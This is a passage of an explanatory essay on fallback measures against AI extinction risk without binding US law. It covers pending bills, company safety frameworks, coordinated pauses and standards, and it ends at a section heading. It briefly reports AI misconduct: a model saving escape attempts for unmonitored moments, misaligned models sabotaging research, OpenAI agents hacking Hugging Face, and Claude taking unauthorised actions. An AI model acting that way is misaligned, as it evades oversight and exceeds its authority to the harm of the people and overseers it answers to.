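# Is There a Plan B for AI Extinction Risk Without Binding National Law? The Alternative Proposals and How Far They Reach

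## The risk, and the national laws that are missing

The extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone, or will take lasting control of the world away from humans. Some AI researchers take the possibility seriously, and so do some heads of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Many of them want national laws that could stop a company from building a dangerous system. The United States, home to most of those companies, has no such law. A fallback, or "Plan B", is any measure that aims to lower the risk while the law is missing, from a company's promise to an international treaty. (Some authors use "Plan B" as the name of one specific plan; here it means any fallback.)

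### How AI could lead to extinction

The argument has several steps, and people who reject it get off at different ones.

The risk starts with how developers make a modern AI model. They train it rather than write its goals into it, letting a program adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well on a huge set of tasks. Developers can only partly inspect why the finished model does well on those tasks, and it may have acquired a goal they never intended, which the field calls misalignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong.

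Testing can miss a bad goal, because a capable model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about one of the pending US bills, gives the example of a model that keeps trying to escape from the closed environment where a company tests it. The company would see fewer attempts whether it had fixed the model's goals or accidentally trained the model to save its attempts for unmonitored moments.

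The usual argument for why an AI with a wrong goal would be deadly is that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has plenty of money and computing power, and can't be corrected by anyone. Humans can switch the system off, so they are an obstacle even if it doesn't hate them.

The argument depends on superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, because a model of ordinary ability could not overpower humanity whatever its goals were. The expected route to superintelligence is AI that does AI research. Each generation of models would help to build a better one, faster, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses an illustrative gap of 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that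 beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That leaves little time to find out whether a model is misaligned, and a misaligned model that does the research could sabotage it or train the next model to share its own goals.

Some of the speed-up has already happened. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, as Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason.

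Takeover and extinction, the last two steps, are different outcomes. A takeover would probably happen gradually. The AI Futures Project suggests an early marker, when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one, when more than a billion people have died. By the late marker, governments may long since have lost the power to intervene. Humans could lose control permanently and survive. They could also die, because the system treats them as a threat or uses up the land and energy they live on. Estimates often combine the two outcomes, so "extinction risk" can include takeovers that humans survive.

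Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism as a separate risk from loss of control and serious economic disruption. In misuse, someone intends the harm, and the developer can do a lot to prevent it at release by filtering requests or limiting who gets the model. Loss of control can happen before release, because companies use new models for their own research first. A law that only requires checks at release would come too late to prevent that. The two risks also differ in scale. The bill discussed in *Congress moves at tech pace* counts 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe, and a law could work well against harms of that size while doing nothing to prevent extinction.

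### How likely experts think it is

In late 2023, the best-known survey, by Katja Grace and colleagues, questioned 2,778 researchers with papers in leading AI venues. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, even though this event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The answers are rough guesses and sensitive to wording, but they show that the worry extends well beyond a fringe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

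Some people inside the companies give higher estimates. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to a count by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Signing the letter did not commit them to a probability estimate or to the view that extinction is likely.

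Many researchers reject the premise that AI could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has dismissed the idea for years, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as an ordinary technology that society will absorb slowly. Doubters tend to see no reason why a trained system should seek power, or they doubt that exceptional research ability would quickly give it control of the physical world. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may still want a fallback, but people who put it near zero will mostly want to know what burdens it would impose.

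### Where the laws stand

Binding national legislation here means a statute, passed by the legislature of a country where companies build frontier models, that can stop a company from training or releasing one. This strict definition excludes executive orders, US state laws and the European Union's AI Act, although all of them put some real duties on developers. It also excludes much of what Congress has been discussing.

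As of 6 December 2026, the United States has no binding national law on AI extinction risk. The proposal that attracted the most attention this year, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, is a discussion draft dated 2 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require frontier AI companies to report serious incidents and publish their safety frameworks (the policies that set out which model abilities trigger which precautions). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would receive $100 million a year and license private auditors to check the companies' work.

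Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far but opposes it as written, partly because of its enforcement provisions. The Center could penalise a company that refused to hire an auditor or hand over records, but a company that did both might be free to ignore the auditor's findings. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, describes the Obernolte-Trahan bill as tougher, because a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the deployment of a product that a verifier found too dangerous. Even on that reading, the power covers only deployment, so a company could keep training the model and using it in-house.

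Bullock's larger objection is that for three years the draft would override, or preempt, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so the draft could freeze the rules at their 2026 level while the models improve. Amodei similarly argues that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and would accept only the narrowest preemption, of specific matters the federal law already covers. Still, Bullock does not think waiting is safe, because serious regulation may become necessary within two years, only the federal government has the resources for it, and an agency cannot build the expertise in a few months.

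*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill drawn from the draft. The bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is more relevant to the extinction argument than its focus on audits and paperwork suggests. According to the official summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), companies would have to report loss of control. They would also have to report any case, outside a planned test, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The bill also contains an emergency authority, though *Congress moves at tech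 pace* notes that this applies only where there is "catastrophic risk". With mandatory reports, the government would learn about trouble much sooner than it does now, but the reports alone would not stop a training run.

Another bill from the same day has more force. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. Its sponsor, the Democrat Ted Lieu, introduced it days after an OpenAI model hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Defying a shutdown order could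 cost up to $20 million a day. That comes to $7.3 billion a year, which would ruin a company near the revenue threshold, though a giant might be able to pay it. The deeper problem is that a kill switch helps only if somebody notices the emergency while the switch still works, and the extinction argument is largely about cases where nobody does.

Only one of these bills, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), clearly meets the definition. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and it would ban superintelligence permanently and set up a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits.

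Schlangen's article in Reason sharply criticises the bill's drafting. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists first the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models automate research, so the bill would seem to criminalise systems that people already use. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. A supporter could reply that a bill to pause advanced AI is bound to cover the most advanced systems. That answers the charge of overreach better than the charge of vagueness, because a ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system must clearly define which systems it covers. Casar has since talked of a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might win some Republican votes.

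None of this is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had come out of committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found that Congress had no consensus and President Donald Trump remained opposed to regulation. The November elections changed Congress's position more than the president's. Members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but a bill will have to survive a presidential veto, as *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

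Britain matters too, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill to create an AI regulator. Bills from individual peers seldom pass without government support, and this one set out general principles and included no power to halt a training run.

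### What the missing laws would do

In June 2026 Amodei was asking for a power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The outline of 30 November reaches further back, into the company. It has five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
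- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A "speed limit" would keep a much stronger new model out of AI research for a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- The government would pace the frontier, with the power to block both releases and internal training or use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

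This would be binding legislation, but it would not halt AI development. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he thinks safe AI is possible. He argues that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the five principles but doubts they are enough. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The underlying disagreement is about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If careful engineering can do it in a year or two, a modest slowdown would help a lot.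 Lifland thinks it will take many years, which no country can secure alone.

The AI Futures Project had worked out four stronger options in August. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. To enforce it, the government could make companies use all their compute (the computing power AI runs on, which depends mainly on specialised chips) to serve existing models to outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap because companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply.

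A second option would limit research on making models more capable. Companies might have to spend 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for capabilities research. Regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, so companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its products would then pay for all the work and give the benefit to its competitors.

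The third option restricts which models may help with AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows AI progress most if that progress is explosive, and has little effect otherwise. People who think recursive self-improvement is hype would therefore give up little by accepting it.

The fourth is a limit on the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require the company to stay below a set level. The group's example supposes a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed, which the regime cuts to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that means a limit of roughly 1% a month for each, which gives a combined risk of about 42% over 18 months. A slower transition would need a lower monthly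 limit to keep the total the same. The group admits that this risk is enormous. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. By December Lifland was arguing that limits on research compute were the better tool for now.

The August proposal would start with the pause, move on to the second or third option, and adopt the risk ceiling once competent assessors exist. According to the proposal, the government could today order companies to slow down with little preparation, although some of the measures may need an act of Congress.

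All four options share a weakness, which is that other countries can catch up if one acts alone. The group puts China's raw lag behind the American frontier at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. A halt by the United States alone would therefore gain about a year, while an international agreement could gain years, perhaps decades.

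### Four tests for a fallback

Lifland states the aim of a halt as preventing dangerous AI "until we know with high confidence how to build those AIs safely". People who share that aim want the halt to be global, lasting and enforceable. Four tests follow from this, and they are the yardstick for every fallback discussed here:

- Coverage: does the measure reach every developer able to build such a system? One that it misses could be enough.
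- Timing: does it take effect before the dangerous system exists? Nobody can correct an irreversible failure afterwards.
- Force: can it stop a company or a government that does not want to stop?
- Duration: does it last until someone has shown that the next system is safe, however long that takes?

An American statute would not pass all four tests either. It could have force and come in time, but it would not cover Chinese developers and would last only as long as the American lead. A fallback that fails a test may still be worth having if it gives safety researchers more months to work or makes a wider agreement easier to reach.

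People who doubt the extinction argument would choose other tests. Londono wants light-touch rules that deal with core concerns without sacrificing innovation, and Schlangen objects to banning systems for harm they could do but have not done. People who hold this view would first ask how much useful technology a measure would sacrifice, and they could consider a halt the worst policy available even if it fully met all four tests above.

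## Company promises and agreements between companies to slow down

A company can stop its own dangerous training run, even though no American statute can. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework. These frameworks began as voluntary documents. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish similar documents, but the companies still write most of the content.

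### How a safety framework works

Anthropic released the first of these policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments that required the company to have certain safeguards ready if a model gained a certain dangerous ability, as Anthropic (2026) describes in its account of a later rewrite.

Biological weapons are the best-developed case. The threshold is roughly when a model could seriously help people of modest means and expertise make one. Anthropic tests each new model for signs of that ability. If a model has it, or the company can't rule it out, Anthropic applies a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. These include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025. It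 left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew what more capable models were like.

Testing a model's risk is the weak step. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

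The ability to do AI research matters most for extinction, and measurements of it are just as loose. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult and subjective to rule out that its threshold for automated AI research had been reached. The April version sets that threshold at AI doubling the overall pace of AI progress, compared with 2018 to 2024. METR's November estimate was that Anthropic was moving at about twice its historical rate. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and would not have been surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3 times. The baselines differ, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but these figures show how hard it would be to tell when it had.

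The company makes the final decision. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy, that decision fell to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers can publish damaging criticism, but they cannot stop the company from going ahead.

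### Whether any company still promises to stop

Anthropic originally promised that its safety levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, in wording quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the promise as covering both development and deployment. Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

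Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous tests made it hard to convince others that a threshold mattered. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, so it had not taken the action Anthropic hoped the thresholds would prompt. And some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

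Anthropic's other reason was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

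The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a roadmap of public but non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. Part of the old pledge survives in conditional form. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

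People who worked on these policies dispute that the main purpose was ever to make companies stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's account, lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". The hope was that company practice would set a minimum standard for regulation or, if political will stayed weak, be the best protection available. Many outsiders saw the policies differently. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer trust any laboratory's safety promises.

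OpenAI still has the closest thing to a promise to stop. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it would halt development of a model at the top danger level, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an internal body to approve release but contains no firm promise to stop training. It too warns that the company's adherence may depend on what other developers do.

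OpenAI's policy was tested in August 2026, when the company paused some model work after finding that its forthcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It has since released Astra. A framework can therefore already produce a delay and new precautions, but a lasting halt would require the company to keep choosing it while its rivals moved ahead.

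### Slowing down together

AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' position this way. An agreement changes a company's choice only if the company can see that the others are keeping to it.

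*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets out an early design for developers to pause together. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. Researchers then study the ability and devise precautions, and nobody resumes until the model meets set safety thresholds. The appeal is that a company that paused after finding a dangerous ability would not fall behind its competitors.

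Interest in a joint slowdown revived in summer 2026. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development, provided that the leading labs took part and could credibly show they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said this was not "a genuine call to slow down". Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its model training.

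The employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's co-founders among the signers, along with Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the text is cautious. The signers say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and want Washington's help in building them. They don't promise to slow down or say when anyone should.

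On 3 September, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework at once (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*). They wanted it to be "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". They think coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, and they turned to the companies because AI was moving faster than governments. Their statement does not specify a limit on training, a trigger, an inspector or a penalty, and leaves those terms to the negotiators.

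In a September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, in a post that *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces. Such evaluators could check whether the companies were keeping a pact, but the companies would still have to agree on what the evaluators should check.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they reach a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but list ways companies could get round it. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Auditors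 would catch that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Companies could also keep finding better training methods and save them up. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, progress could jump to roughly where it would have been without the limits.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as deals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves, whatever the companies' intentions. They judge others under a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by rivals not to build better products resembles a limit on output, and Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Companies can't count on safety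 as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could lower this antitrust risk without a new statute by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety cooperation under the rule of reason, as a proposal in Lawfare explains. This would help most with shared research and less with a pause, because guidance from federal agencies doesn't stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. However, a company can still decide on its own to slow down, so antitrust law is no excuse for not doing so.

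### Burning the lead

The leading AI company can slow down alone and stay ahead if it pauses for less time than its nearest rival needs to catch up. This strategy, called "burning the lead", is Plan C in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal. The group's preferred plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under Plan C, which is meant for a world without that cooperation, the leading company holds back its next step and uses its researchers, chips and best models for safety work instead.

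A similar Plan C by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, assumed in 2025 that the leader would be two to nine months ahead of less careful companies. A company with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks and still be about six weeks ahead, but a four-month stop would put it a month behind. Working at half speed would use up the lead half as fast, so a three-month lead would last six months.

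Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is an insider's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits only the lower part of Greenblatt's range. A nine-month lead would be plausible if the nearest careless rival were Chinese and every American company cooperated. The leader also can't see its rivals' unreleased models, so it has to guess how much time it has.

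Even a well-judged stop would be much shorter than the time people say they need. Amodei argues in his September essay that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. That is four to eight times as long as a three-month lead. Lifland thinks the work will take many years.

The subtraction may be too pessimistic, because if much of a rival's progress comes from imitating the leader, the rival also slows down when the leader stops. This is why the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's catch-up time is longer than China's raw lag. But a rival that stole the leader's weights or methods would immediately erase the lead, so a company that plans to use up its lead by slowing down has to secure its weights and methods first.

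A company must also decide when to use its lead for safety research. A month of this research is probably most valuable when the company has very capable models to study and to help with the work, shortly before they become too dangerous to use. But a company that saves its whole lead for that moment risks failing to recognise it, or finding that its board, investors or government won't let it stop.

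### Anthropic's six-week delay

The clearest recent example of a company slowing itself down came in November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text.) Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

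Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because only the pretraining run has stopped. Anthropic's researchers can still look for better methods, with help from the models they already have, and improve those models through later stages of training. When the run starts in January, they can apply whatever they have found by then.

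Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei wants written into law. Lifland estimates that, if the company kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later. The delays add up because the wait recurs with every new model, but they stay modest because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

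The length of a delay doesn't fully measure its value, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would lose far more time than that. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that work is happening. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway. Another saw more than a delay, because the company was also making a sacrifice by moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

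Earlier slowdowns were even narrower. Anthropic paused training in some environments after its model, Claude, took unauthorised actions. During the pause, it added live monitoring and strengthened the closed test areas. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that frontier AI development needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

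### The record on past promises

Companies have kept some of their voluntary commitments. Anthropic switched on its Level 3 safeguards in 2025, and by November 2026 it had begun working with the embedded evaluators it had promised in September. Its policy also encouraged imitation, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The wider record is patchy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Their Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%. The scores depend on what companies had disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores reflect, but a rival deciding whether it is safe to slow down can't rely on precautions it doesn't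 know about.

Some failures were small. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Other failures affected the substance of the promises. In May 2025, the same month it activated Level 3, Anthropic amended its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team the following year. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received that share.

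These cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that a company will usually keep a promise that requires little sacrifice, and will revise one that requires a lot when the time comes to act on it. A promise to stop just short of building superintelligence would require the most sacrifice.

### Whether a careful company should be at the front

Anthropic argues that the world is safer with a careful company at the frontier than without one. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The effect is stronger for a company in the lead, though Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

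Anthropic has also said that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing, a line Stephen Downes highlighted in his comments on Amodei's September essay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and 60% of the time when somebody else does, then Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

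The calculation treats the speed of the race as fixed, which critics dispute. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's racing makes others race too, towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice. If the others would slow down without Anthropic competing, and their chance of success rose to 75%, the advantage of staying in would fall to 5 points. If that chance rose above 80%, Anthropic would be making things worse by staying in. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to stay in the race has a reason to assume it is small. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also questions motive, writing that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

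On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", the day before the company's shares went on sale to the public. The signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and that the organisers also cited the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

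Amodei agrees with Anthropic's critics that fully automated self-improvement would be dangerous and that commercial pressure makes the risks worse. They disagree about what the other companies would do if Anthropic stopped. The statement's thousand signatures are good evidence that Anthropic has lost the trust of many people who share its worries, but they don't show how the other companies would respond.

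### How company action does on the four tests

Company promises and agreements cover too few developers. A safety framework binds one company at most. A pact between the leading American companies and Google DeepMind would cover more, but any developer could refuse to join, and Amodei's plan leaves China to a separate step between governments.

Timing is the strongest point of company action, because a company can stop tomorrow without waiting for a legislature. That matters if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Under the frameworks, however, companies lose some of this advantage because they stop only after they see signs of danger. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker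 than expected even if the driver knows where the edge is.

None of these promises or agreements can force a company to stop if it doesn't want to. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator could still embarrass a company or give its staff a reason to resign, which might influence a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

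A company that slows down alone can do so only while its lead over competitors lasts, and a joint slowdown lasts only as long as its least patient member is willing to continue. The state lawmakers wanted the labs to cooperate until safety had demonstrably overtaken capabilities. Anthropic specified its delay in weeks. Pachocki's limits are closer to what the lawmakers wanted because they would last until researchers reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, but they are still only a proposal.

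## Safety standards, outside testing and limits on acceptable risk

Pachocki's milestone would help only if rival companies agreed on what it meant and an outsider could check that they had reached it. Other industries use technical standards to set shared definitions and independent testers to check that companies meet them. A technical standard is a published description of how to do something properly, such as testing a brake or reporting a fault. Following it is usually voluntary unless someone with power over the company requires it.

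### How a standard gains force

A government can require testing as a condition of buying AI models. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has announced that its AI testing centre will help the federal purchasing agency evaluate models for USAi, a platform that gives government staff access to AI tools. A company whose model did badly could lose federal sales, but it could still sell the model to other customers and train the next one.

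Private customers can apply similar pressure. A firm that builds a railway signalling system expects the maker of each component to state the conditions under which it is safe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that AI developers do the same. At present the customer gets the model without the monitoring and other controls that the developer's safety claims depend on, and has to design new ones. This pressure would mostly reduce accidents in ordinary products, because a company's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't sold.

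Courts can compare a company's conduct with a published standard when they decide whether it took reasonable care, and insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore the standard. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) suggests that breaking AI safety rules should count as evidence of negligence.

A standard has the most force when a regulator adopts it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the Federal Aviation Administration, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic aircraft accidents. The agency can also ground an aircraft, but no US agency has a similar role for frontier AI.

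### Who writes the standards for AI

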